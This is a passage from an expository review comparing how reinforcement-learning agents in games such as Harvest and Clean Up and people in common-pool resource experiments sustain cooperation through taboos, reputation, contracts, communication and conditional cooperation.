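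The populations with the pointless extra taboo earned the most for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage for these populations in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

Their explanation depends on the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop hitting unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and learn to avoid the forbidden berries only once violations are reliably punished. Hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to avoid each colour of berry separately. A second taboo produces more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing, and the improved enforcement then helps them learn both taboos.

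Köster and colleagues stopped the agents' training and placed each one in an empty room with a single marked agent. This test gives better evidence of what each agent had learned than counting hits in a crowded game, where agents affect one another's behaviour. Agents from the populations with two taboos hit the marked agent sooner. Among the populations with one taboo, agents from those that punished more readily early in training were much less inclined to eat the poisonous berry later (r = −0.86). The relationship was weaker with two taboos (r = −0.46) and could have been due to chance.

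*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reports that some populations with one taboo later went back to hitting agents indiscriminately, while none with two taboos did. In further runs, the benefit of the extra taboo tended to be larger when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry, though not consistently.

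A taboo on eating the last apple in a patch might help in Harvest for the same reason, since it would replace a slow loss of regrowth with an immediate penalty. Someone would still have to mark the offenders and reward the punishers, as the designers did here.

### Reputation in Harvest

A reputation score can show agents which others have over-harvested. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski tested whether that information is enough by itself, in a small project at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. They rebuilt Harvest for ten agents and let each agent see the others' scores. Eating isolated apples or hitting another agent with the time-out beam lowered an agent's score, and passing an isolated apple by raised it. They left the agents' rewards unchanged and hoped the agents would learn to target the greedy.

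With reputation scores, agents fired slightly less than in a trial that had the beam but no scores, and rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed. Greedier agents were not clearly hit more often. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that the agents' policies were too similar for reputation to be worth learning about. The experiment had only one trial per condition, so it can't rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the earlier argument, since agents could tell from the scores whom to punish but had no added reason to do it.

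*Gossip Agents*, published in October 2026, describes a Harvest experiment in which reputation does affect reward. Ten DQN agents form opinions of those they can see. An agent's reputation falls if it eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and rises if it stands next to such an apple without eating it. Its reputation also falls if it fires at an agent with a good reputation, but not if the target has a bad one. At every step, each agent receives its own reputation as extra reward.

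Over ten runs, agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each per episode. Without reputations, the figure peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50, while the average time of collection moved earlier, from about step 480 to step 260. Agents with reputations also spent less time in time-out.

The experiment compared agents that kept their opinions to themselves, agents that averaged them with those of agents within five squares, and agents that averaged them across the whole population. Wider sharing made the harvest more sustainable, and punishment was most accurate when everyone shared opinions. But equality was also lowest in that case, perhaps because everyone punished an agent with a bad reputation, which left it little chance to recover. Sharing opinions locally kept most of the gain in sustainability without that loss of equality.

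Punishment may have had little to do with the restraint in these groups. A perfect reputation is worth 1 point per step, as much as eating an apple at every step, and agents earn it partly by leaving the last apples alone. The scoring rules also penalise hits on agents in good standing, which accounts for some of the accuracy of the punishment. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the reputation reward and remove the punishment beam.

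### Gifts and contracts

Agents can also influence one another through gifting, in which an agent may give away some of its own reward at any step, for example to a neighbour that has spared an apple. But the gift is voluntary. Once the neighbour has spared the apple, a selfish agent does better to keep its reward, and a neighbour that expects this has no reason to spare the apple. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, and propose binding contracts instead.

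Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for transferring reward between agents. The rule might, for example, take reward from an agent for every apple it picks from a sparse patch. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and the program then makes the transfers automatically for the whole game. Agents can still take any action, but some actions now earn them less reward.

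Suppose the contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs. The table shows an agent's reward without and with the contract.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, unchanged | −3 becomes −1.5 |
| Agent defects | 0 becomes −1.5 | −2, unchanged |

With the contract in force, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Each can expect a payoff of −1 if both sign and −2 if either refuses, so both have a selfish reason to sign. Unlike a gift, the payment is agreed before either agent acts.

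The same reasoning applies to Hardin's pasture. Suppose each added animal earns its owner 1 and causes damage of 5, shared equally among ten herdsmen. The owner gains 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 by adding one, so any charge above 0.5, paid to the other nine, would deter him. If they all add an animal, each ends up with 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 if nobody does. Each herdsman should therefore be willing to accept the charge if the others do, which makes signing conditional, as in reciprocity. Once the contract is in force, however, restraint is his best choice whatever the others do.

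In Harvest, the contract applied to any apple with fewer than four others within a radius of 5. An agent that ate one had to pay the others a sum between 0 and 10, which the proposer chose. If the payment is 2, eating the last apple of a patch gives an immediate reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The contract also removes the incentive to take the apple before another agent does, because the other agent would have to pay too. Christoffersen and colleagues left out the punishment beam.

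They trained groups of two, four and eight agents in two stages. For most of the training, they imposed contracts at random so that the agents learned how to play under each one and what it was worth to them. They then kept the agents' play fixed and trained them only to propose and accept contracts. Groups of four and eight earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and more than selfish agents, whether or not they could give gifts. Agents given the same contracts but ordinary training did less well in Harvest, probably because they chose contracts before learning how to respond to them. In groups of two, selfish agents did best because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

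The charge gives agents a direct reason to spare apples, but the experiment measured total reward, not whether they did so when they had the chance. The designers also decided what counted as over-harvesting and left the agents to set only the rate of the charge, while the program detected every violation and collected every payment. Fishers who agree to a quota have to arrange the monitoring and collection themselves, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem.

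Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if a single agent makes the proposal, agents can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it could also demand a transfer of 1 from its partner for signing. The partner would then get −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 0. Limiting the size of transfers would make the result fairer but might rule out the best contract. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can make proposals.

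## How people behave in common-pool resource experiments

People in common-pool resource experiments usually deplete the resource when they cannot talk to one another. They often keep agreements that nobody enforces, and they pay to fine one another even though nobody rewards them for it. The agreements raise the harvest much more reliably than the fines do. Researchers still dispute how much of people's restraint comes from reciprocity, partly because most tests of reciprocity use games without a resource to harvest.

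### An investment game for eight people

Around 1990, Elinor Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker turned Gordon's model of a fishery into a laboratory game. Eight people each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round. They divide them between a private account with a fixed return and a shared account, the common pool, where the return per token falls as the group invests more. Investing in the pool corresponds to sending out boats. With the figures in EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page of an online economics handbook, a player who has e tokens and invests x of them earns, in cents,

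5(e − x) + x(23 − 0.25X),

where X is the group's total investment.

If the group invests X tokens in total, it gains 18X − 0.25X² cents compared with leaving everything in the private accounts. The gain peaks at 324 cents when X = 36, or 4.5 tokens each. A selfish player earns most by investing 36 − Y/2 tokens, where Y is the total invested by the other seven. All eight can do this at once only if each invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64 and a gain of 128 cents, or 39.5 per cent of the maximum. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, as in Gordon's fishery after free entry.

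A selfish player, who invests 36 − Y/2, takes more when the others take less, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. If the other seven invest 8 each, the selfish player also invests 8, but if they invest only 4.5 each, the selfish player invests about 20.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports that groups that could not communicate obtained on average only 34 per cent of the maximum gain when each person had 10 tokens, and 21 per cent when each had 25. Total investment was close to the prediction for selfish players in the first case and approached it over time in the second. But in many sessions no participant invested the predicted 8 tokens, so the match between the theory and the group average is poor evidence that anyone reasoned as the theory assumes.

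EconPort describes a simpler rule that participants reported using in a version of the game, which was to invest more when the pool paid more per token than the private account and less when it paid less. The two returns are equal when the group invests 72 tokens in the pool, so this rule pushes total investment past the selfish equilibrium. Because everyone reacts at once, the group also overshoots, and total investment rose and fell in pulses. Someone who follows the rule cuts back after a round of over-investment because the return was poor, whether or not anyone else showed restraint.

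### Agreements and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements alone, fines alone and both together. The table gives average yields in the 25-token game as a percentage of the maximum gain, taken from Ostrom's later summary.

| Condition | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21 | – |
| One discussion | 55 | – |
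| A discussion before every round | 73 | – |
| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93 | 90 |

In the 10-token game, repeated discussion raised the yield from 34 to 99 per cent. Participants made their choices anonymously after talking, and the experimenters did not enforce any of their agreements. Participants learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. They scolded the whole group at the next meeting.

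Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk" because breaking one carries no penalty. In explaining why they work, Ostrom gives more weight to the promises themselves, and to the trust that grows when the totals show that most people are keeping them, than to discussion helping people find the best joint strategy. She cites an experiment in which Moir announced the optimum to participants. Their behaviour changed in the next round and then went back to what it had been, so knowing what would be best for the group was evidently not enough. Keeping a promise because others keep theirs would be a form of reciprocity, although the totals alone cannot show whether any one person's restraint depended on the others'.

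In the experiments with fines, players saw each player's investment listed by computer number and could pay a fee to have another player fined. They did this more often than theory predicts, despite the second-order free-rider problem. They mostly fined heavy investors, and they fined less often when the fee was higher. The fees and fines added up to more than the gain from the improved harvest.

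The last row of the table needs some caution because it covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with. Their members broke agreements 4 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent in groups that talked before every round without fines.

The game also has no stock that carries over between rounds, so a greedy round does no permanent damage. It has no spatial layout either. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, point out that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly regulate where, when and how people harvest, rather than how much. Players who can choose only a number of tokens cannot agree on rules like these.

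### Harvesting in real time

Later experiments gave people a resource much closer to the apples in Harvest. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, had 33 groups of five students collect tokens on a shared grid of 20 by 50 cells, half of them filled at the start. Each student moved a figure with the arrow keys and earned a cent per token. At each time step, an empty cell produced a new token with probability

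p × n/8,

where n is the number of the eight surrounding cells that held tokens and p is a constant. As in Harvest, nothing grows in a cell with no tokens nearby.

All 33 groups emptied the grid in the first round, in 82 seconds on average. Each person collected about 180 tokens, whereas a steady harvest of two tokens per second would have yielded about 540. Participants spent the remaining three minutes or so looking at a blank screen. Groups that continued under the same rules did no better in the second or third round.

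In the first round, the groups that collected more tended to be more unequal. Their slower members left tokens uncollected, which seeded regrowth for the faster members to collect. This made the resource last longer, although nobody had coordinated.

In the second round, some groups divided the grid into five private plots. People could still take tokens from a neighbour's plot, but each stolen token carried a 10 per cent chance of being caught by the program. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that, so the expected profit on a stolen token fell from 0.5 to zero to −0.5. In 20 of the groups, each member could pay 50 tokens to introduce the plots, which took effect if at least three paid. Forty-six of the 100 people paid, and nine groups adopted the plots.

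Groups that adopted individual plots collected 278 tokens per person, compared with 178 in groups that voted on plots but did not adopt them. Their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. Groups did about as well when the experimenters imposed plots, collecting 289 tokens per person. The same students who had stripped a shared grid could look after a plot of their own, so ignorance of regrowth does not explain the first round. *Mine or ours?* (2022), a brain-imaging study of 50 people, also compares shared and private resources. It links sharp falls in both to reduced activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in valuing outcomes.

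Thirty per cent of participants never stole a token, although the first few thefts were profitable on average. The others stole mostly from just across the border, and stole more when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. They did not steal more from people who had stolen from them. Janssen and colleagues conclude that this imbalance between plots, rather than retaliation, drove the theft.

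In the third round, everyone returned to open access. Groups that had chosen plots collected more than in the first round, 1,002 tokens compared with 892. The members who had paid for the rule kept harvesting cautiously, and those who had voted against it collected much of what the cautious members left. The cautious members' restraint does not seem to have depended on how the others behaved.

### When people can talk on the grid

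Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, kept a similar resource open to everyone for three rounds. (TURFs, or territorial use rights in fisheries, are claims to fish a particular stretch of water.) Groups that could not communicate depleted the resource quickly in every round, while those that met between rounds worked out informal rules.

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010) gives the fullest comparison of talk and fines in such a setting. Again 33 groups of five took part, now on a 29-by-29 grid that started with 210 tokens. In a four-minute period, a group that grabbed everything right away would collect only a few more than 210 tokens. A group that kept half the cells full and cleared the grid just before the end could expect 665.

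Each group played three periods with text chat, fines or both, and three with neither; the order varied between groups. Players could fine each other at any time during play, and each fine took one token from the player who imposed it and two from the target. Groups that began with neither chat nor fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first.

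In a regression over all 198 periods, chat added an estimated 92 tokens per group. Fines added an estimated 4 tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero, and combining the two brought no significant gain beyond their separate effects. People mostly used the chat to discuss when and where to harvest. A common plan was for everyone to wait for a set time so that the tokens could multiply. Groups that started with chat alone collected about as much after they lost it.

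Groups that started with both chat and fines did worse once they lost both, but only if they had used the fines. Punishment seems to have weakened whatever agreement they had reached.

The researchers suggest that a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret. Someone who loses two tokens might have been fined for moving too fast, harvesting in the wrong place or collecting too much. In periods with chat, people slowed down after a fine, but without chat they behaved no differently from anyone else. Without chat, 13 per cent of those fined retaliated, compared with 9 per cent with chat. Participants who couldn't chat often gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not fining.

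By 2021, researchers had tested communication in 24 laboratory experiments on common pools, and it helped in all of them. Letting participants fine each other substantially raised efficiency in only one of seven studies. Larger groups did worse in two of seven studies, though hardly any groups had ten or more members. Uncertainty about the size of the stock increased harvesting in all 16 studies that varied it.

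People can also show restraint when reciprocity is impossible. In *Management of common pool resources in a nation-wide experiment*, Tisserand, Hopfensitz and colleagues had 2,813 people in eleven French cities each decide once how much to take, without knowing their place in line or what earlier people had taken. When the resource regrew quickly, people took more than when it regrew slowly, but still less than would have been best for the group.

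### Measuring conditional cooperation

Janssen, in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, lists conditional cooperation, trust, social norms and reputation as better explanations of how people use shared resources than pure selfishness. Conditional cooperation is hard to isolate in the experiments above, because a person who harvests more slowly after a discussion may be returning the others' restraint, but may also be keeping a promise or following good advice.

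Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, used a public-good game to isolate conditional cooperation. They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student kept was worth 1. Each token contributed to the group project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

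Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table would count, so every entry could affect real earnings. This method, called the strategy method, is the human counterpart of freezing an agent and changing its partner's behaviour. The game was played only once, so being generous could not lead to better treatment later.

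A selfish person would contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. If the other three contribute everything, a free-rider gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while someone who also contributes everything gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. But half the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent always gave nothing. Another 14 per cent raised their contributions up to about half the endowment and then lowered them, and the rest fitted no clear pattern.

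In *Conditional Cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) reviewed 17 replications and found that roughly three in five people were conditional cooperators and one in five were free-riders. Very few people contributed a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did.

Most conditional cooperators only partly match what others contribute, so their reciprocity does not maintain cooperation by itself. This helps to explain why contributions in repeated public-good games usually start near half the endowment and then fall. If everyone gives 80 per cent of the previous round's average, a starting average of 10 tokens falls to 8, then 6.4, and reaches about 4 after four rounds, even with no free-riders. If half the group are free-riders and the rest still give 80 per cent, the average falls from 10 to 4 in one round.

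### From contributing to harvesting

The shares of types come from games in which people contribute rather than harvest. In the public-good game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In the investment game, where people harvest, the selfish choice rises by half a token for each token the others hold back, so a conditional cooperator has to resist more temptation as the others show more restraint. Where people harvest from a stock, retaliation can also exhaust it, as in Harvest.

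The wording of a choice also affects how people behave. In a 1986 experiment by Brewer and Kramer, people in large groups kept more for themselves than people in small groups when the task was to contribute, but group size made no difference when an equivalent task was to take from a common pool. *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, a 2026 review of 165 sources by Martin, Timmons and Lunn, treats public-good games, common-pool games and games with a threshold as distinct structures, which seems wise.

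Some studies have looked for conditional behaviour in how much people harvest. *What Motivates Common Pool Resource Users?* (Velez, Stranlund and Murphy, 2009) used common-pool games in three regions of Colombia to compare several models of motivation. A mixture of self-interest and conformity, meaning a wish to harvest about as much as the others, best described average behaviour. People took less than pure self-interest predicts but more than was best for the group.

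Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game*, studied 58 pairs. The pool refilled completely if the two players together took no more than half of it. Before each round, participants saw a made-up probability that they would play another round together. The researchers calculated that two selfish players could sustain conditional cooperation if this probability was at least 11/16, or about 69 per cent. They classed 26 per cent of plays as conditional cooperation, and these plays were significantly more common above that threshold.

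A selfish player would also respond to the threshold, so this result is stronger evidence that people use reciprocity as a strategy than that they value it for its own sake. Pairs who sat in the same room also consumed less than pairs in separate rooms. Bonfrisco and colleagues did not pay participants according to their earnings in the game, so participants had no financial incentive to take more or to hold back.

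### Forests and fishing grounds

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests together. Members played a public-good game with the strategy method, and the researchers compared the share of conditional cooperators in each group with measurements of young trees in its forest.

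Groups with more conditional cooperators, as identified in a contribution game, had forests in better condition. Conditional cooperators also spent more of their own time patrolling the forest for people who broke the rules. Behavior in the game was therefore informative about harvesting, partly because conditional cooperators enforced the rules as well as restraining their own use.

The direction of causation is harder to establish, because the researchers could not assign conditional cooperators to groups at random. People who live beside a well-run forest may learn from it that cooperation is worthwhile, and bring that expectation to the game.

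*A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) found a similar link among individuals. Fishers who showed more concern for others in a public-good game exploited their fishing grounds less in daily life, as did those who were more patient in a separate test. Patience matters here for the same reason the discount factor matters in Harvest. Other comparisons of games with field behaviour have found no such link, so a person's choices in a game do not reliably predict how that person will fish or cut wood.

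### Reciprocity or confusion

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West have argued, with several colleagues, that much of the apparent cooperation in public-good games comes from people who misunderstand how to earn the most. The selfish choice in these games is to contribute nothing, so any mistake looks generous. Contributions fall as people learn, which looks as if they are giving less because others gave too little.

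In *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2013) tested whether people contribute out of concern for others. Some participants, who did not know that other people were involved, put money into a "black box" that returned an amount by an undisclosed rule. They put in about as much as people contributed in the ordinary game. Participants contributed less when they were told more explicitly how their contributions benefited others. When the researchers raised the return so far that contributing everything would earn a participant the most, people still held some back, apparently more from error than from kindness.

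Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-Based Learning Explains the Decline in Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, compared rules that might describe how people change their contributions between rounds. Under payoff-based learning, a person who has lowered their contribution lowers it again if they earned more as a result, and raises it if they earned less. This rule described behaviour better than conditional cooperation did. Signs of conditional cooperation disappeared when participants received clearer information about the consequences of contributing.

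*Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) is the most direct challenge to the strategy method. In the study, 72 people filled in the usual table knowing that their partners were computers, which could not benefit from a contribution. About half were still classified as conditional cooperators and about a fifth as free-riders, much as in games with people. Those who misunderstood the game contributed more, and passing the standard comprehension questions did not guarantee understanding. The computer partners serve as a control, and apples that disappear without a neighbour taking them can serve as a similar control for learning agents.

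Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin later ran a larger study, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference for Conditional Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2022), in which 845 people completed the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Participants contributed 89 per cent as much to computers as to people. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and contributed nothing with computers.

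Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion Cannot Explain Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*. They gave participants more training and added a question that directly tested whether each person knew which choice earned the most. With these changes, people contributed significantly more with human partners than with computers, and the distribution of types differed between the two. The researchers suggest that those who still contributed with computers were mainly following social norms, and that they applied out of habit a rule that makes sense among people.

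The two sets of results are less contradictory than the titles suggest. Many people misunderstand the game under standard instructions, but some conditional cooperation remains when training reduces the misunderstanding. The earlier literature therefore probably overstates the share of conditional cooperators. It is unclear by how much, because habit could explain almost any contribution people make when playing with a computer, and intensive training might lead participants to guess what the experimenters want to see.

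The objection has less force against the harvesting experiments, because confusion there can look like greed. If eight people in the 25-token investment game chose at random, they would invest 12.5 tokens each on average, well above the 8 that selfish players would invest, and the group would lose money on the pool. Random choice cannot produce the 73 per cent yield of groups that talked before every round. Slow learning about one's own payoffs doesn't explain that yield either, since a player who learned perfectly would end up investing 20 tokens while the others held back.

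The 10-token version is much weaker evidence. Random choices would average 5 tokens, close to the optimum of 4.5, and yield about 93 per cent of the maximum gain. A group could therefore nearly match the 99 per cent obtained by groups that talked, even if no member intended restraint. However, groups that could not talk obtained only 34 per cent, so they were not choosing at random, and discussion must have changed how groups chose.

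## Learning agents and people compared

Most comparisons between learning agents and people use results from different games. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues instead had people and agents play the same game, Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river. Both cleaned more when they could see how much each group member was cleaning. But the agents had a built-in motive to keep up with the others' cleaning. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment in Harvest.

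### People and agents in Clean Up

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues recruited 120 people through University College London and put them in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, with the order reversed for half the groups. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked the same and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point. The instructions called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting environmental concern.

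The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents in each condition. Every agent had its own network and learned by an actor-critic method from 100 million steps of play with randomly drawn partners. The researchers then stopped all learning, divided each population into 24 groups of five and recorded seven episodes per group. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the agents' information about the others' cleaning rather than hiding it completely, because people can still follow a nearby player for a short time even when everyone looks alike.

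### A penalty for cleaning less than the group

Each agent receives its ordinary reward from the game plus an intrinsic reward for reputation:

r_int = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0).

Here c_self is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. At each step, the program multiplies the agent's previous total by 0.97 and adds 1 if the agent has just cleaned, so the weight of each cleaning step halves about every 23 steps. Each agent has its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and β, between 0.16 and 0.20. The penalty for falling behind the average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for being ahead of it by the same amount.

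One agent's cleaning gives the others a reason to clean. If nobody has cleaned recently and one of the five agents cleans for a single step, the average rises to 0.2. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, the cleaner's penalty is 0.14 and each other agent's is 0.54. If a second agent then cleans for a step, its own penalty falls to about 0.11, while the penalty for each of the remaining three doubles.

The formula resembles the inequity aversion described earlier, but it compares work instead of income. It has the same weakness as the matching reward for imitators, since the penalty is zero both when everyone cleans equally and when nobody cleans. The motive can spread cleaning through a group, but it doesn't reward the group for starting. In training, every episode began with a polluted river and an empty orchard, so the agents could eat nothing until somebody cleaned.

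### The size of the effects

The table gives averages per episode. Turn-taking and territoriality are scored from 0 to 1. A turn-taking score of 1 means all five players go to the river in strict rotation, and a territoriality score of 1 means no two players use the same part of the river.

| Measure | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
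| Group's points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps of cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When players were identifiable, people cleaned 18 per cent more and earned 25 per cent more, while agents cleaned 41 per cent more and earned 78 per cent more. All the differences between the two conditions in the table are statistically significant. The totals for people and agents are not directly comparable, because the human episodes had twice as many steps and the apples and pollution appeared at different rates.

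Anonymous groups of people did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable groups and earned 80 per cent as many points, so Hughes, Zhu and colleagues overstate the result for people when they write that anonymity destroys cooperation in this game. The agents' cooperation depended much more on whether players could be identified.

They also conclude that people and agents both solved the problem by taking turns instead of dividing up the river. The evidence is stronger for agents than for people. If a random member of the group made each trip to the river, the expected turn-taking score would be about 0.59. The human averages, 0.58 and 0.62, are close to that, while identifiable agents scored well above it. The score also depends on how many members clean. If three players rotated perfectly and the other two never cleaned, the score would be only 0.5, so the small rise among people may have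 come from more of them cleaning rather than from keeping to a rota.

Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more, among both people and agents. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 29 per cent of people's gain from being identifiable and 47 per cent of agents' gain. However, the researchers did not assign groups to take turns, so some other difference between the groups could have raised both the scores and the earnings.

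They argue that agents and people both prefer rotation because it is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river, pollution soon rises and apples become scarce, which gives the others a reliable cue to clean. Five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate stretches of river long enough to learn that this arrangement would work. People do not start by moving at random, but they may be used to video games that reward exploring the whole map.

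### How much the match proves

The designers built a concern for reputation into the agents rather than leaving them to learn it. They also told the agents which behaviour counted as contributing and gave them a running record of it. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this shared knowledge of what counts as a contribution is a limitation. The experiment therefore shows that agents with this motive respond to anonymity in the same direction as people. It does not show that selfish learners would acquire the motive or that people have the same one.

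A questionnaire after the games gives some separate evidence about people's motives. Participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 out of 7 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. About 94 per cent said they had paid attention to the five bars. But identifiable players could also see whether the others were doing their share, so conditional cooperation, as well as concern for reputation, could have raised their cleaning.

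Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that anonymity distinguishes their model from the alternatives, because inequity-averse agents and imitators don't need to identify one another. But the reputation reward doesn't require identification either, since it uses only the agent's own cleaning and the group's average. Cooperation fell among the anonymous agents because noise corrupted the information this reward depends on. Similar noise in the rewards seen by inequity-averse agents, or in the actions seen by imitators, would probably reduce their cooperation too.

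By the end of training, the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that it works by helping the agents discover that cleaning is useful, rather than by giving them a taste for altruism. But an effective penalty is also small once everyone complies, so a small intrinsic reward could still be what keeps the agents cleaning. A better test would be to remove the intrinsic reward after training, let the agents keep learning and see whether they still clean. When Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators that surrounded a cooperative innovator, its cleaning soon declined.

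The human result comes from a single experiment. McKee, Hughes and colleagues had already reported its data in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), so the 2025 paper is not a replication.

Clean Up is also a public-good game, and its incentives may differ from Harvest's. In the human games, players who cleaned for at least 76 steps counted as cooperators. They averaged 372 apples each when all five cooperated, but a lone defector among four cooperators averaged 466, so players had a clear temptation to free-ride. However, a lone cooperator averaged 150 apples, while players in groups with no cooperators averaged 110. If these averages reflect the effect of cleaning itself, a selfish player would do better to clean when nobody else does. In Harvest, by contrast, Guo and colleagues estimated that fear of other defectors was the only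 motive to defect. Information about others' conduct might therefore work in Harvest by reassuring players, while in Clean Up it mainly has to counter the temptation to free-ride.

### The missing experiment in Harvest

No published experiment appears to have had people play Harvest, either with each other or with trained agents. The closest human evidence comes from experiments by Janssen and his colleagues in which people collected tokens on a grid. Perolat and colleagues name these games as the most similar to their own, but each person played only a few rounds.

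People do over-harvest in other games with a stock that can collapse. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* describes 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups that harvested a virtual forest. Only one group from each country settled at the largest harvest the forest could sustain. About half of the others had harvested the forest past the point where it could recover, or were heading that way.

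*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) makes a Harvest experiment easier to run by providing software for grid games that people and trained agents can play together in a web browser. In its demonstration, a cooking game, people paired with an agent tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, while the pair's overall performance did not change. In a mixed Harvest group, a healthy stock could hide a similar division in which only the people or only the agents show restraint.

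### Mechanisms side by side

Until someone runs such an experiment, the comparison has to rely on results from different games. For each mechanism, the table gives one piece of evidence from learning agents and one from people.

| Mechanism | People | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Talking helped in all 24 common-pool experiments that had tested it by 2021. | Hertz and colleagues know of no multi-agent learning model that explains why talking helps. |
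| Territory | Groups that could talk but not punish divided the space into equal regions, as Hertz and colleagues report. | The only armed agent in Harvest drove the other eleven out of its territory and kept the apples there growing. |
| Punishment | People pay to fine heavy users, although the fines often fail to raise the harvest. | Selfish agents in Harvest learned to fire time-outs because these removed competitors. |
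| Conditional cooperation | About three in five people give more when others do in contribution games, though confusion inflates the figure. | Selfish learners acquire it mainly in two-player games, and designers built it into the imitators in Harvest. |
| Anonymity | People in Clean Up did 15 per cent less cleaning when anonymous. | Agents with a reputation motive did 29 per cent less. |
| Experience | Groups in Clean Up played for about 28 minutes after a tutorial. | Each agent in the same study trained for 100 million steps, or 69 days of non-stop play at the human pace. |

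Communication is the largest gap in the comparison between learning agents and people. Hertz and colleagues list several possible reasons why it helps people, including coordination, trust and social pressure, and note that experiments have not settled which of them matters. A constructive tone seems to matter more than the specific content of the messages. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to know which features of human communication a message channel between agents should reproduce. A channel that helped agents take turns, for example, would not necessarily let them make anything like a promise.

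Both people and learning agents can divide a resource into territories. People who talk can agree on equal plots, while agents in Harvest held theirs by force. People also rotate between places when some grow faster than others, or when users have unequal access to a shared supply. On an irrigation canal, for example, equal plots can still leave some farmers without water.

Agents and people differ in experience, which affects the whole comparison. In Clean Up, human groups did not improve significantly between the first and last episode of either condition, so they must have relied largely on the tutorial and on what they already knew. People also don't go through the early stage of training in which agents act randomly, and Janssen and colleagues' groups depleted the resource on their grid from the first round.

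### Conditional cooperation without a reciprocal motive

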